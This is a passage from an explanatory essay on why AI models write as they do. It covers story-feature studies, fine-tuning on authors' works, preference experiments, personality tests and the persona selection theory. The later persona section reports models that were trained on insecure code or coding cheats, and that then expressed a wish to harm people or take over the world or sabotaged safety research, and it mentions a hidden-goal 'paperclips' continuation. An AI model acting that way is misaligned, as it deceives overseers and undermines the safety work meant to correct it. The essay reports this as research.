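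That doesn't explain why models from rival companies resemble each other. Russell and colleagues represented each story as a point in a space whose dimensions were narrative features, then averaged the points for each source. The human average was further from every model's average than any two models' averages were from each other. Overlapping training text and similar post-training are likely reasons, and the models may also have copied each other, as with the lighthouses. Sun and colleagues gave Grok's answers to a classifier that hadn't been trained on any of them and could only name other models. It attributed 82.8 percent of the answers to ChatGPT. This is suggestive, but a resemblance can't show whether one model copied another, or which one did.

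Models can be told apart even though their stories overlap a great deal. In the *StoryScope* data, the averages of two models were typically 4.3 units apart, while a typical machine story was 27.4 units from its own model's average. Any one feature is therefore only weak evidence of which model wrote a story, but combining hundreds of features gives stronger evidence.

Suppose that each of 100 features appears in 55 percent of one model's stories and 45 percent of another's. Guessing the author from one feature will be right 55 percent of the time. If the features are independent, counting how many of the 100 appear will give the right answer about 84 percent of the time, and with 400 features this rises to about 98 percent. Real features overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice, but combining many weak clues in this way worked for attributing the disputed Federalist Papers. A high score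 from a classifier shows that two models differ consistently, but the differences may be small, and a reader with one story from each might not notice them.

### Thirty models trained on one author each

If a model's style follows the text it imitates, training it on one good writer should change its prose a great deal. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this against professional and trainee writers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and paid them 75 dollars for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and George Saunders.

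For each passage, the writers got 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. In the second, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's works.

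Readers then saw a human passage and a machine passage side by side, without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they chose the better-written one. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the one closer to it. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. The table gives the odds ratios. A value of 1 means readers had no preference, and a value above 1 means they preferred the machine passage.

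| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages when the models were only prompted, but preferred the machine's after fine-tuning. The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were, because they divide the odds of picking the machine's passage by the odds of picking the human one. A ratio of 8.16 means that the writers picked the machine's passage about 74 percent of the time, and 1.87 means about 58 percent. The second preference is fairly narrow, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of 1.16 to 3.02. General readers favoured the machine more, but they agreed with each other very little, so their taste is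 harder to determine.

Fine-tuning also removed most of the usual signs of machine prose. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages as machine-written and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers were less likely to choose passages with higher detector scores, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that link. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it.

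### The objective behind the change

Chakrabarty and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. They cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. They then trained the model to produce the original passage when asked to write one with that content in the author's style. They don't specify the loss, but supervised fine-tuning ordinarily uses next-token prediction, and they describe no preference data or reward signal.

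The researchers started with an assistant that had already been through post-training, so this isn't a test of prediction on its own. But further training in next-word prediction, on better-chosen text, reversed the trained writers' verdict. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that predicting the next word makes machine prose bland. It fits much better with the historian Dan Cohen's complaint about the text the models were trained on. The researchers generated every passage, before and after fine-tuning, at a temperature of 1, so a change in sampling doesn't explain the difference.

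The model may have learned from the extra training how a particular author writes, or it may mainly have lost habits it got from post-training. The amount of text made no noticeable difference, although one author had published two books and another more than twenty. That would make sense if GPT-4o had already learned a good deal about these authors and the fine-tuning mostly removed the assistant's style. But losing clichés wouldn't by itself make a passage sound like Han Kang and not like George Saunders, and the trained writers' preference was much stronger on style than on quality. Probably both happened. To separate the two effects, one could have the model trained on Saunders imitate Han Kang and see how far its scores fell.

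Memorised sentences are another possible explanation, since a model fine-tuned on books can reproduce their text. The researchers left the target passages out of the training data, checked the output for copied wording and regenerated the passage in the rare cases where they found any.

Several other features of the design limit the result:

- Each fine-tuned model contributed a single passage, which readers compared with three human ones, so the second condition rests on 30 machine passages.
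- The fine-tuned models had trained on an author's complete works, while the study gave the human writers 20 excerpts.
- GPT-4o corrected the fine-tuned models' grammar and awkward phrasing before anyone read them, and the researchers generated a passage again if it left out required content.
- The human competitors were imitating someone else's style, which is not what most of them would choose to write.

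### Whose choices the model repeats

If the fine-tuned models did capture something of each author, much of what readers value in an author's prose would be learnable as a set of probabilities, even though a person arrived at it by choosing. An author who cuts adverbs or ends scenes a line early does so for reasons. The books show the effects of those reasons without stating them, and a model has to reproduce the effects to predict the books well.

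A sceptic can accept this and still say that the choices are second-hand, because the author made them and the model repeats the pattern without the reasons. Ted Chiang objected that imitation produces derivative work, and better imitation doesn't answer that objection. But the human writers in this experiment were imitating too, and most people would say that they were choosing their words. Readers compared the style of the passages and often preferred the model's, so style can't be what separates the two cases. The difference would have to be in how each passage was written.

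The experiment also left the larger choices to the original authors. The instructions described what happened in each passage, based on a summary of the author's own version, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent events. The training passages were at most 650 words, which is long enough to learn how an author builds a paragraph but too short to learn how the author builds a plot. The differences that Russell and colleagues found in subplots, time jumps and endings mostly show up in longer texts. A model fine-tuned in this way might write a page that passes for Atwood's but still write a whole story with a single plot and a narrator who explains the moral.

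## What models choose when they are offered story elements

Russell and colleagues found that most machine-written stories have no subplots. A model may write simple plots because it favours them or because it handles complicated ones badly. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate preference from skill by having models choose the elements of a story without writing it.

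### Twenty ingredients out of two hundred

The researchers, at the South Korean university KAIST, wrote 200 "constraints", most of them single sentences describing something a story might contain or a way of telling it. There are fifty each for events, style, characters and settings, and each group of fifty has five categories of ten.

The study tested six commercial models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. In the main version of the task, a model was given all 200 constraints in random order, without the names of the groups. It had to select the 20 that would be most useful for writing a single story and give a reason for each. Beforehand, one of three instructions described the model as just a writer, a writer known for technical excellence, or an innovative writer who breaks the rules of storytelling.

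Each model did this 160 times under each instruction, which makes 2,880 runs and 57,600 selections. The researchers also made 30 passes through a set of five versions of the task, which differed in what the model saw and how many constraints it could pick. Two versions showed one group at a time and so took four runs each, which brings a single pass to 11 runs. The whole study therefore has

6 models × 3 instructions × (11 × 30 + 160) = 8,820 runs

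### Style ahead of plot

Jung and colleagues report their main result as a rate ratio, which is how often the models selected constraints from one group divided by how often they selected event constraints. Since every group has 50 constraints, random selection would give ratios of about 1. The last column uses the ratios to show how many constraints would come from each group in a typical selection of 20.

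| Group | Example of a constraint | Rate ratio | Approximate number out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Short, fragmented sentences that break grammatical rules | 1.78 | 7 |
| Setting | A time when past, present and future arrive out of order | 1.28 | 5 |
| Event | Two brothers quarrel and stop speaking for months | 1.00 | 4 |
| Character | A protagonist who thrives on applause and headlines | 0.98 | 4 |

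The 95 percent confidence interval for style runs from 1.74 to 1.82, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the result. But the interval doesn't account for the choice of constraints, and a different library of 200 constraints might give a different ratio.

Within the style group, the models selected constraints on tone and mood 2.27 times as often as constraints on narrative perspective. This may have little to do with style, because many tone and mood constraints suit any plot. One example is a balance between inner reflection and outer events. Event constraints describe particular incidents, so they are harder to combine. A story about an earthquake that scatters families across a continent has little room for a spaceship whose crew is forgetting its traditions. Anyone choosing 20 constraints for one story will tend to take those that rule out the least. That can't be the whole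 explanation, because the average selection works out to about 1.4 narrative perspectives, and most of those exclude one another. The study had no human participants, so we don't know whether novelists would choose differently.

The models mostly avoided the ten constraints of the form "Write like Virginia Woolf", selecting them about a third as often as constraints on perspective. GPT-5 never selected one, while Qwen-Max selected them more than seven times as often as Gemini. Jung and colleagues take the general avoidance as a sign that models favour a recognisable kind of expression over a particular author's voice.

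Jung and colleagues' own data complicate this reading. Five of the tone constraints describe a particular author's style without naming the author. The models selected the one based on Woolf, which specifies fluid consciousness and vivid sensory detail, about twice as often as expected by chance, and the one based on James Baldwin nearly as often. So at least for these two authors, the models seem to have been avoiding the name. A company worried about copyright might train its model not to imitate named writers, and GPT-5's perfect record looks more like the effect of such a rule than of a preference. The researchers accept that restrictions of this kind may partly explain the selections.

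Most of the models divided their selections among the four groups in similar proportions. GPT-4.1 was the exception, selecting style constraints 64 percent more often than Gemini. GPT-5, from the same company, selected them 35 percent less often than GPT-4.1. The models differed more on individual categories. For example, o4-mini selected disruptive events, such as a cyberattack or an unexpected visitor, about three times as often as Gemini.

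When told to be innovative, the models selected the same proportion of style constraints as they did under the plain instruction, but they selected event constraints 19 percent less often, character constraints 29 percent less often and setting constraints 36 percent more often. They chose fewer cities, homes and train stations, and more alien worlds and dreamlike times. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a stereotyped idea of creativity, in which an unusual place substitutes for an original plot or character.

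### Labels, quotas and ease of writing

In one version of the task, the researchers named the four groups of constraints and required the models to choose five from each. The share of selections that went to tone and mood was 3.8 percentage points lower than in the main version, and the share that went to characters' motives was 3.5 points higher. The quota explains much of this change, because the models had been choosing about seven style constraints and could now choose only five.

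The largest shifts in the study come from comparing the quota version with one that showed a single labelled group and asked for five constraints. The share for "Write like" constraints rose by 15 points, and the share for events that change what someone understands fell by about 21. These figures are hard to interpret because a category makes up a fifth of the options in one version and a twentieth in the other. The researchers adjusted for that difference, but if they simply subtracted the share expected by chance, a category that no model ever selected would move from 20 points below expectation to 5 points below, an apparent rise of 15. The labels and quotas may therefore have done little to make models favor imitation.

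In another comparison, which is easier to interpret, the models saw the unlabelled list but could select as many constraints as they liked. No category's share differed from its share in the main version by more than 3 percentage points.

Jung and colleagues also tested whether the models choose style because they are good at it. They asked GPT-4.1, the model that leaned most strongly toward style, to select either the constraints that would contribute most to a story's quality or those that would make the story easiest to write. When asked about ease, it selected style constraints 11 percent less often and event constraints 22 percent more often. This counts against the idea that the leaning comes only from skill. However, the test covered only one model, and the constraints a model selects as easy may not be the ones it handles well.

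### What would make the pattern a preference

A preference in the behavioural sense requires more than a large rate ratio. The model should still favour the same story elements when the wording and layout change. If it favours A over B and B over C, it should also favour A over C. And if the preference is meant to explain the model's stories, it should have some effect on what the model writes.

*Style over Story* does best on the first of these. Shuffling the list prevented any constraint from gaining from a fixed position, and models leaned towards style under all three instructions. But each constraint appeared in only one wording, so the study can't show whether models would choose the earthquake more often if it were rephrased. It also doesn't test whether the choices fit together in the required sense, because an average over thousands of selections can hide contradictory ones. Nor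 does it examine the writing, and Jung and colleagues say the link between selections and later stories still needs to be studied.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether models' survey answers stay the same when the layout changes. They gave five leading models 180 opinion-survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered, and either reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change affects a question's meaning, but both changed every model's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. Someone who used only one format could easily have mistaken an effect of layout for a cultural leaning.

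### Choices that fit together

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that models' choices are consistent with one another. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and argued that the choices reveal coherent value systems, not just biases repeated from the training data. More capable models made more coherent choices.

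One way to measure coherence is to count cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If choices were random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. When Wang and colleagues had their 20 models choose which questions to answer, the more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. The trend was weaker for work tasks. Once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured whichever option was in a certain position, the correlation was −0.25, too small to distinguish from zero with 13 models.

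Both studies forced the models to pick one option, and a forced choice looks the same whether a model leans strongly one way or hardly at all. Khan and colleagues repeated part of *Utility Engineering* with an added option to express indifference, and the original paper's high-level findings did not replicate.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an option matters. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each of 24 models. They asked the model which of two values it puts first to get its stated ranking, and used its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas to get its revealed ranking. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

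When models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, every model did so at least 48 percent of the time. Leaving those answers out improved the match between the models' abstract preferences and their choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation often fell to zero or below. A complete ranking of 16 values is therefore partly a result of forcing the models to choose. The models may still have priorities, since "depends" is a sensible answer to many dilemmas.

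The story task is less prone to this problem. When a model could select any number of constraints, it could leave out any it didn't favour, and the results changed little. But no version let it mark two constraints as equally good.

### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have also looked for stable tendencies in models by giving them personality tests designed for people. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) used two questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates items such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers varied the text around each item and checked whether the two questionnaires gave similar results. If a model scores high on extraversion in one and low in the other, the scores are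 weak evidence about the model. The researchers also gave the models 11 other tests expected to relate to at least one of the traits.

The more advanced post-trained models passed these checks with acceptable reliability, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). Modern models tend to score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, but unlike a person's scores, theirs are very easy to change with a prompt. The review reports that after such a change, a model's scores could predict how it performed on a later task.

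In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found much less connection between models' answers and their behaviour. They first compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training made most trait scores more stable when they repeated the questions. They then gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology experiments, with known links to personality in humans. One task measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. Another tested whether the model would change its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

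Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those went in the direction found in humans, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82 percent of its links in the human direction. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to the user.

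These results are strong evidence against the claim that a questionnaire measures a model's personality. They are weaker evidence against models having stable tendencies, because the test assumes that a model's traits should relate to its behaviour as a human's do. A model could consistently choose melancholy stories, for example, and a questionnaire item about parties would not detect it. If significance meant the usual 5 percent threshold, 24 percent is well above what chance would produce, so some of the scores did go with differences in behaviour, though not reliably the differences found in humans.

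Jung and colleagues cite this gap and respond that choices within a single domain may be more reliable than broad self-descriptions. That is plausible, since choosing a mood for a story is much closer to writing the story than agreeing with a statement about parties is, although choosing a mood is still different from writing a story that conveys it.

### From choosing to writing

Some of the best evidence that models' choices match their free writing comes from Wang and colleagues, though it concerns questions rather than stories. They took text the models wrote when free to write anything, and had a language model write 20 questions that would call for similar text. The models then chose which questions to answer from a pool of these 20 and 180 real ones from Quora. Nearly every model chose the invented questions most often, ahead of requests for explanations, technical help or relationship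 advice. The gap between a model's most and least favoured kinds of question was typically large enough for it to choose the favoured kind 97 percent of the time.

So the subjects these models choose seem to be related to what they write freely. But the invented questions were the only ones in that comparison that a model had written, and the same study found that models favour well-written questions. Some of the preference may therefore be for the questions' polish rather than their subjects. Having a model rewrite the Quora questions in the same style would help to separate the two.

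Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, directly compared the stories that models write with the stories they choose, and found that the two can differ. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through post-training. At each stage, the model wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured how surprising a story was by its average loss per token under another model.

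Post-training made the stories more predictable. Surprise per token, measured with a base model from the other family, fell by 7 to 9 percent for OLMo-2's stories and 24 to 25 percent for Zephyr's. As judges, however, the trained models were barely more likely to pick predictable stories, which is evidence that the training didn't give them a preference for such stories. When asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point compared with its base model. The study used only ten story prompts, so the true growth could be as much as about five points for the pairs that differed most.

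When asked which of two texts was more creative, one Zephyr model chose a story with its words scrambled over the intact story in 87 percent of pairs. It chose the intact story 88 percent of the time when asked which was better. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this model treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", much as the models in the KAIST study turned to alien worlds when told to be innovative. Nik Khah and Bahreini also asked the final Zephyr model for a story that it would give a probability below 10 percent. The results were no less predictable than its ordinary stories, and the researchers think the model used melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms.

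These models are far smaller than the ones in the KAIST study, and predictability is only one property of a story. Still, this result and the lighthouse stories are both reasons not to assume that a model's selections predict what it will write. Jung and colleagues' models selected a densely built, urban setting about 3.7 times as often as expected by chance, and the present-day world of digital networks about 2.7 times as often. When the models that Hamilton and Mimno tested were asked for any story at all, they put a lighthouse in half of their stories, which would have been hard to guess from the selections. The findings don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and the library had no lighthouse to select.

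The reasons models give for their choices don't close the gap either. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) studied the explanations that two reasoning models produced while rating prose passages, then weakened one feature of a passage at a time to see what changed the score. The scores depended much more on structure and voice than on vocabulary alone. That fits the KAIST finding fairly well, since voice is part of style. But the explanations did not always match the scoring, so the reason a model gives for each of its 20 constraints may not be why it chose that constraint.

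Researchers could easily test this directly by having each model select its constraints and then, in a separate conversation, write stories with no constraints. Readers who don't know the selections would mark which constraints the stories satisfy. If GPT-4.1 leans towards style more than Gemini does, the stories should show some of that difference.

A model can express a personality in its writing when the prompt supplies one. In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) gave ten models the personality scores of 290 real people and had them write each person's life story in the first person. Other models then estimated the scores from the stories alone. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.75 with the original scores, about 85 percent of the level that people reach when they take the same test twice. The detailed profiles therefore affected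 what the models wrote, whereas Han and colleagues' instruction to be agreeable barely changed what a model did. Because the prompts supplied the traits, the experiment doesn't show what a model favours when nobody assigns it a personality.

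## The theory that the assistant is a character the model learned to predict

Most users of Claude or ChatGPT never describe a personality in their prompts, but the answers still show a recognisable one. In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic proposed an explanation they call the persona selection model. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many kinds of people during pre-training, because predicting what people write requires some idea of who is writing, and that post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. In their view, the way to predict what an AI assistant will do is to ask what that character would do.

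If this theory is right, the two views of machine writing explain different things. Next-token prediction explains how the model acquires a personality, and that personality explains why the model makes one choice rather than another.

### Predicting text by predicting people

Marks, Lindsey and Olah illustrate the first step with a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and doesn't know that he has been after the same job for months. In the finished story, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To assign that ending a high probability, a model needs to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

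*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values, style and other characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the text. A model that infers the persona from the first paragraph will have a lower loss on the second.

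Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not claim to have originated the idea. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a model like GPT is best understood as a simulator, which can produce a character with goals without having those goals itself. In "the void" (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the first chat assistants were an odd thing to simulate. Developers asked base models to predict the words of a helpful AI assistant before any had existed, so the training text contained very little about what one would be like.

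Developers can get a crude assistant without any post-training. In 2021, Anthropic researchers gave a base model a prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, and the model continued in the same role. This assistant is plainly a character in text the model predicts. The theory's main claim is that post-training makes the character more detailed, but the assistant is still a character the model predicts. Developers now describe the character at length. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default.

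### Each training example as evidence

Marks, Lindsey and Olah treat post-training as a kind of inference. In effect, a base model assigns probabilities to the different characters the Assistant might be. Each training example raises the probability of characters who would have given the answer in that example and lowers the probability of those who wouldn't.

Suppose there are only two candidates, a careful programmer and a saboteur, and the model initially gives the saboteur a probability of 1 percent. A training example then shows the Assistant adding a security hole to some code, which nobody requested. The careful programmer would do this 2 percent of the time and the saboteur 60 percent. Bayes' rule gives

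new odds of saboteur = old odds × (0.60 ÷ 0.02) = old odds × 30

The trait to predict is willingness to give harmful advice. In this example, the saboteur gives harmful advice in half its answers and the careful programmer in one in a thousand.

| Examples of unrequested security holes | Probability of saboteur | Chance of harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 23% | 12% |
| 2 | 90% | 45% |

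Neither example contained any advice. Harmful advice becomes more likely only because a character who adds a security hole unasked would probably also give harmful advice. If the user had asked for the security hole, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would have supplied it equally often. The odds would be multiplied by 1, so the model would learn nothing about the Assistant's character.

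All these numbers are invented, and a network doesn't keep a list of characters and apply Bayes' rule to it. The calculation predicts the direction of a change much better than its size. Taken literally, it would make the saboteur nearly certain after thousands of examples. But in the forum discussion of Anthropic's post, Marks noted that broadly malicious answers are still quite rare in models trained on insecure code, though more common than before the training.

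### Traits that arrive together

Experiments on cheating at code match the example closely. Researchers trained a model to answer short programming tasks with code that contained security holes the user hadn't asked for. The model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination.

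When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, the desire for world domination did not appear. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. The insecure-code experiment had the same outcome when the prompts requested insecure code. The training answers were essentially the same in both versions, so their content alone can't explain the difference.

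A less psychological explanation, though, is that a model may tie a behaviour to whatever prompt accompanied it in training. Zhao and colleagues' small models mostly mentioned goblins only under the persona prompt they had trained with, and mentioning goblins isn't evidence of anyone's morals. Training with a request for insecure code might similarly confine the bad behaviour to prompts that contain such a request. A fair comparison would train with an equally conspicuous sentence that doesn't excuse the cheating, such as a remark about the weather. If the bad traits still spread, then the meaning of the request was what had confined them.

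Other results are harder to explain without something like a character. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of U.S. states as 38. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of a sentence saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. It wrote in German when told to answer as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

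Marks, Lindsey and Olah also cite assistants' remarks that training did not obviously encourage. Claude told a customer of a vending-machine business that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example of a runaway AI's goal. These remarks probably come from human text, since no developer would reward them. But a model could repeat a familiar phrase about ancestors or paperclips without simulating a whole character, so they are weaker evidence than the training experiments.

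### Directions for traits

If post-training selects a character that the base model could already simulate, the internal machinery for the character's traits should exist before post-training. Researchers can look for it with persona vectors, a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025.

1. Prompt a model to answer questions in a way that shows a trait, such as malice, and then in a way that shows its opposite.
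2. Have a second model discard the answers that are incoherent or don't show what the prompt asked for.
3. Average the activations over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other, as Maar and colleagues did with rhyme sounds.

The result is a direction in the space of activations. Adding it while the model writes strengthens the trait, and Lambert explains that subtracting it suppresses the trait.

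*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B that its developers had saved during pre-training and published. The study covered four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Early copies couldn't follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model write what Alex would do, for instance after finding a neighbour's lost wallet.

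Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pre-training. Vectors from the base model steered the fully post-trained version towards the same traits. Humour developed much later than malice and had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because malice is shallow and common online, whereas humour takes more skill with language.

They conclude that pre-training sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". The claim about pre-training is too strong for the evidence. A direction for malice shows that the model has a concept of malice it can apply to both Alex and the Assistant, but not how the Assistant got its particular mix of traits. The earliest vectors also pointed in a fairly different direction from the final ones, with a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction.

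Post-training also strengthens some persona effects and weakens others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how strongly personas with various attributes change a model's answers. In OLMo-3, training on example answers strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Most effects kept their direction, as the theory would predict. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could read emotion from base models as accurately as from post-trained ones, although a probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe reads.

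### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the Assistant among other characters. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer and ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

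In all three models, this direction ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. On a scale where the two most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the default Assistant (the models answering as themselves) was 0.03 from the professional end. On the next nine directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for all the roles. Steering along this axis changes which character the model presents. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was a language model called Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

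The researchers also added the axis to base versions of Gemma and Llama, which had not been trained as assistants, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions describing therapists and consultants and fewer describing people with a religious purpose. So the direction that marks the Assistant in a finished model already represents helpful professionals in a base model.

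This is some of the best internal evidence for the theory, though it doesn't rule out every alternative. A model that learned the Assistant as something entirely new would probably still represent it partly by its resemblance to helpful people. Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant as an amalgam of many character types, a looser idea than selecting a single character. They also found that post-training keeps a model in this region only loosely. In conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI, all three models drifted away from the Assistant over several turns.

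### Learning from characters in stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the relation between the Assistant and fictional people more directly than any of these studies. The researchers trained models to write short stories with only human characters, then checked whether the Assistant showed those characters' traits in ordinary conversations.

In one experiment, each story showed someone helping another person with a spreadsheet or a painful event. The helper always gave good advice and never stated a preference. Only the narration hinted at one, for example by describing fingers that paused mid-keystroke when the spreadsheet came up. The researchers then had the model, Kimi-K2.6, choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task.

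| Training stories | Chose the spreadsheet task |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Helper shows no preference | 43% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% |

The liking also extended to tasks that no story had mentioned. Models trained on stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over requests for comforting books and films 61 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent after the neutral stories. This is a preference in the behavioural sense, and the models acquired it by learning to predict narration about someone else.

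The Assistant was more likely to pick up a habit from a character who resembled it. In another set of 8,000 stories, half had a polite, helpful character who started talking about bees when told not to do something, and half had a dismissive character who talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. When a user told the Assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful character's habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive character's about 10 percent. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive character's habit.

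Some of the resemblance is surprising. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for the name of a university on a cup or a sweatshirt, then filled in either an elite university or a less famous one. The Assistant picked up the habits of the characters linked to elite universities 49.6 percent of the time and those of the other characters 21.7 percent of the time, although nobody had trained it to think of itself as a graduate of any university.

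These results support one part of the theory and challenge another. They suggest models represent the Assistant and fictional humans in much the same terms, since otherwise a cup with "Yale" on it should make no difference. But the stories contained no information about who the Assistant was, and a habit of bringing up bees probably doesn't belong to any character from pre-training. *Story Imprinting* therefore describes the process as matching internal states. If the model's state in a conversation resembles its state at the corresponding point in a story, it does what followed in the story.

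Selection from characters the model had already learned can't explain the bees. The training must have changed what the model predicts about helpful people in general, including the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah could accept this as a form of refinement, but it makes "selection" a less accurate description.

### Objections and the theory's own doubts

Anthropic is confident that the persona selection model describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or will stay true. The main worry about completeness is that reinforcement learning can create goals without any character to imitate. Networks that started from random numbers have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. A language model that gets enough reinforcement learning might also acquire goals that don't belong to any persona.

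Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe a modest way in which a system could act on a goal that none of its personalities has. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking. The model might learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch personalities whenever boredom gets too high. The system as a whole would then behave as if it wanted to hold the user's attention, even though none of the personalities did. A more extreme view, popular online, is that the network is an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. At the opposite extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. They say they don't know which of these views is closest to the truth.

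The length of post-training also matters, because the characters come from pre-training. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, but Marks, Lindsey and Olah had not found that the theory predicted behaviour less well by the end of that year. In the forum discussion, a reader who had worked through the AI 2027 scenario expected long training on tasks to distort the Assistant gradually without replacing it. Marks compared the result to a mammal's forelimb, which may have become a wing or a flipper but still has the same origin. If the Assistant changes that much, knowledge of human characters will be less useful for predicting its behaviour. The assistant axis study used models from 2024 and 2025, so its results may overstate how human-like the newest assistants are internally.

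Some model behaviour doesn't fit any plausible person. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks, Lindsey and Olah attribute such cases to the model's limited ability to portray the character, much as a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50 degrees can't write a competent chemist. That is a reasonable explanation for arithmetic errors, but it doesn't explain every oddity. ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, for example, came from a reward in training rather than a lack of skill.

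Excuses like this lead to the objection that the theory is too flexible to be proven wrong. One reader on the forum argued that it could have explained the opposite result in the insecure-code experiment just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so a model that inferred a character from such code should have become sloppy but remained kind.

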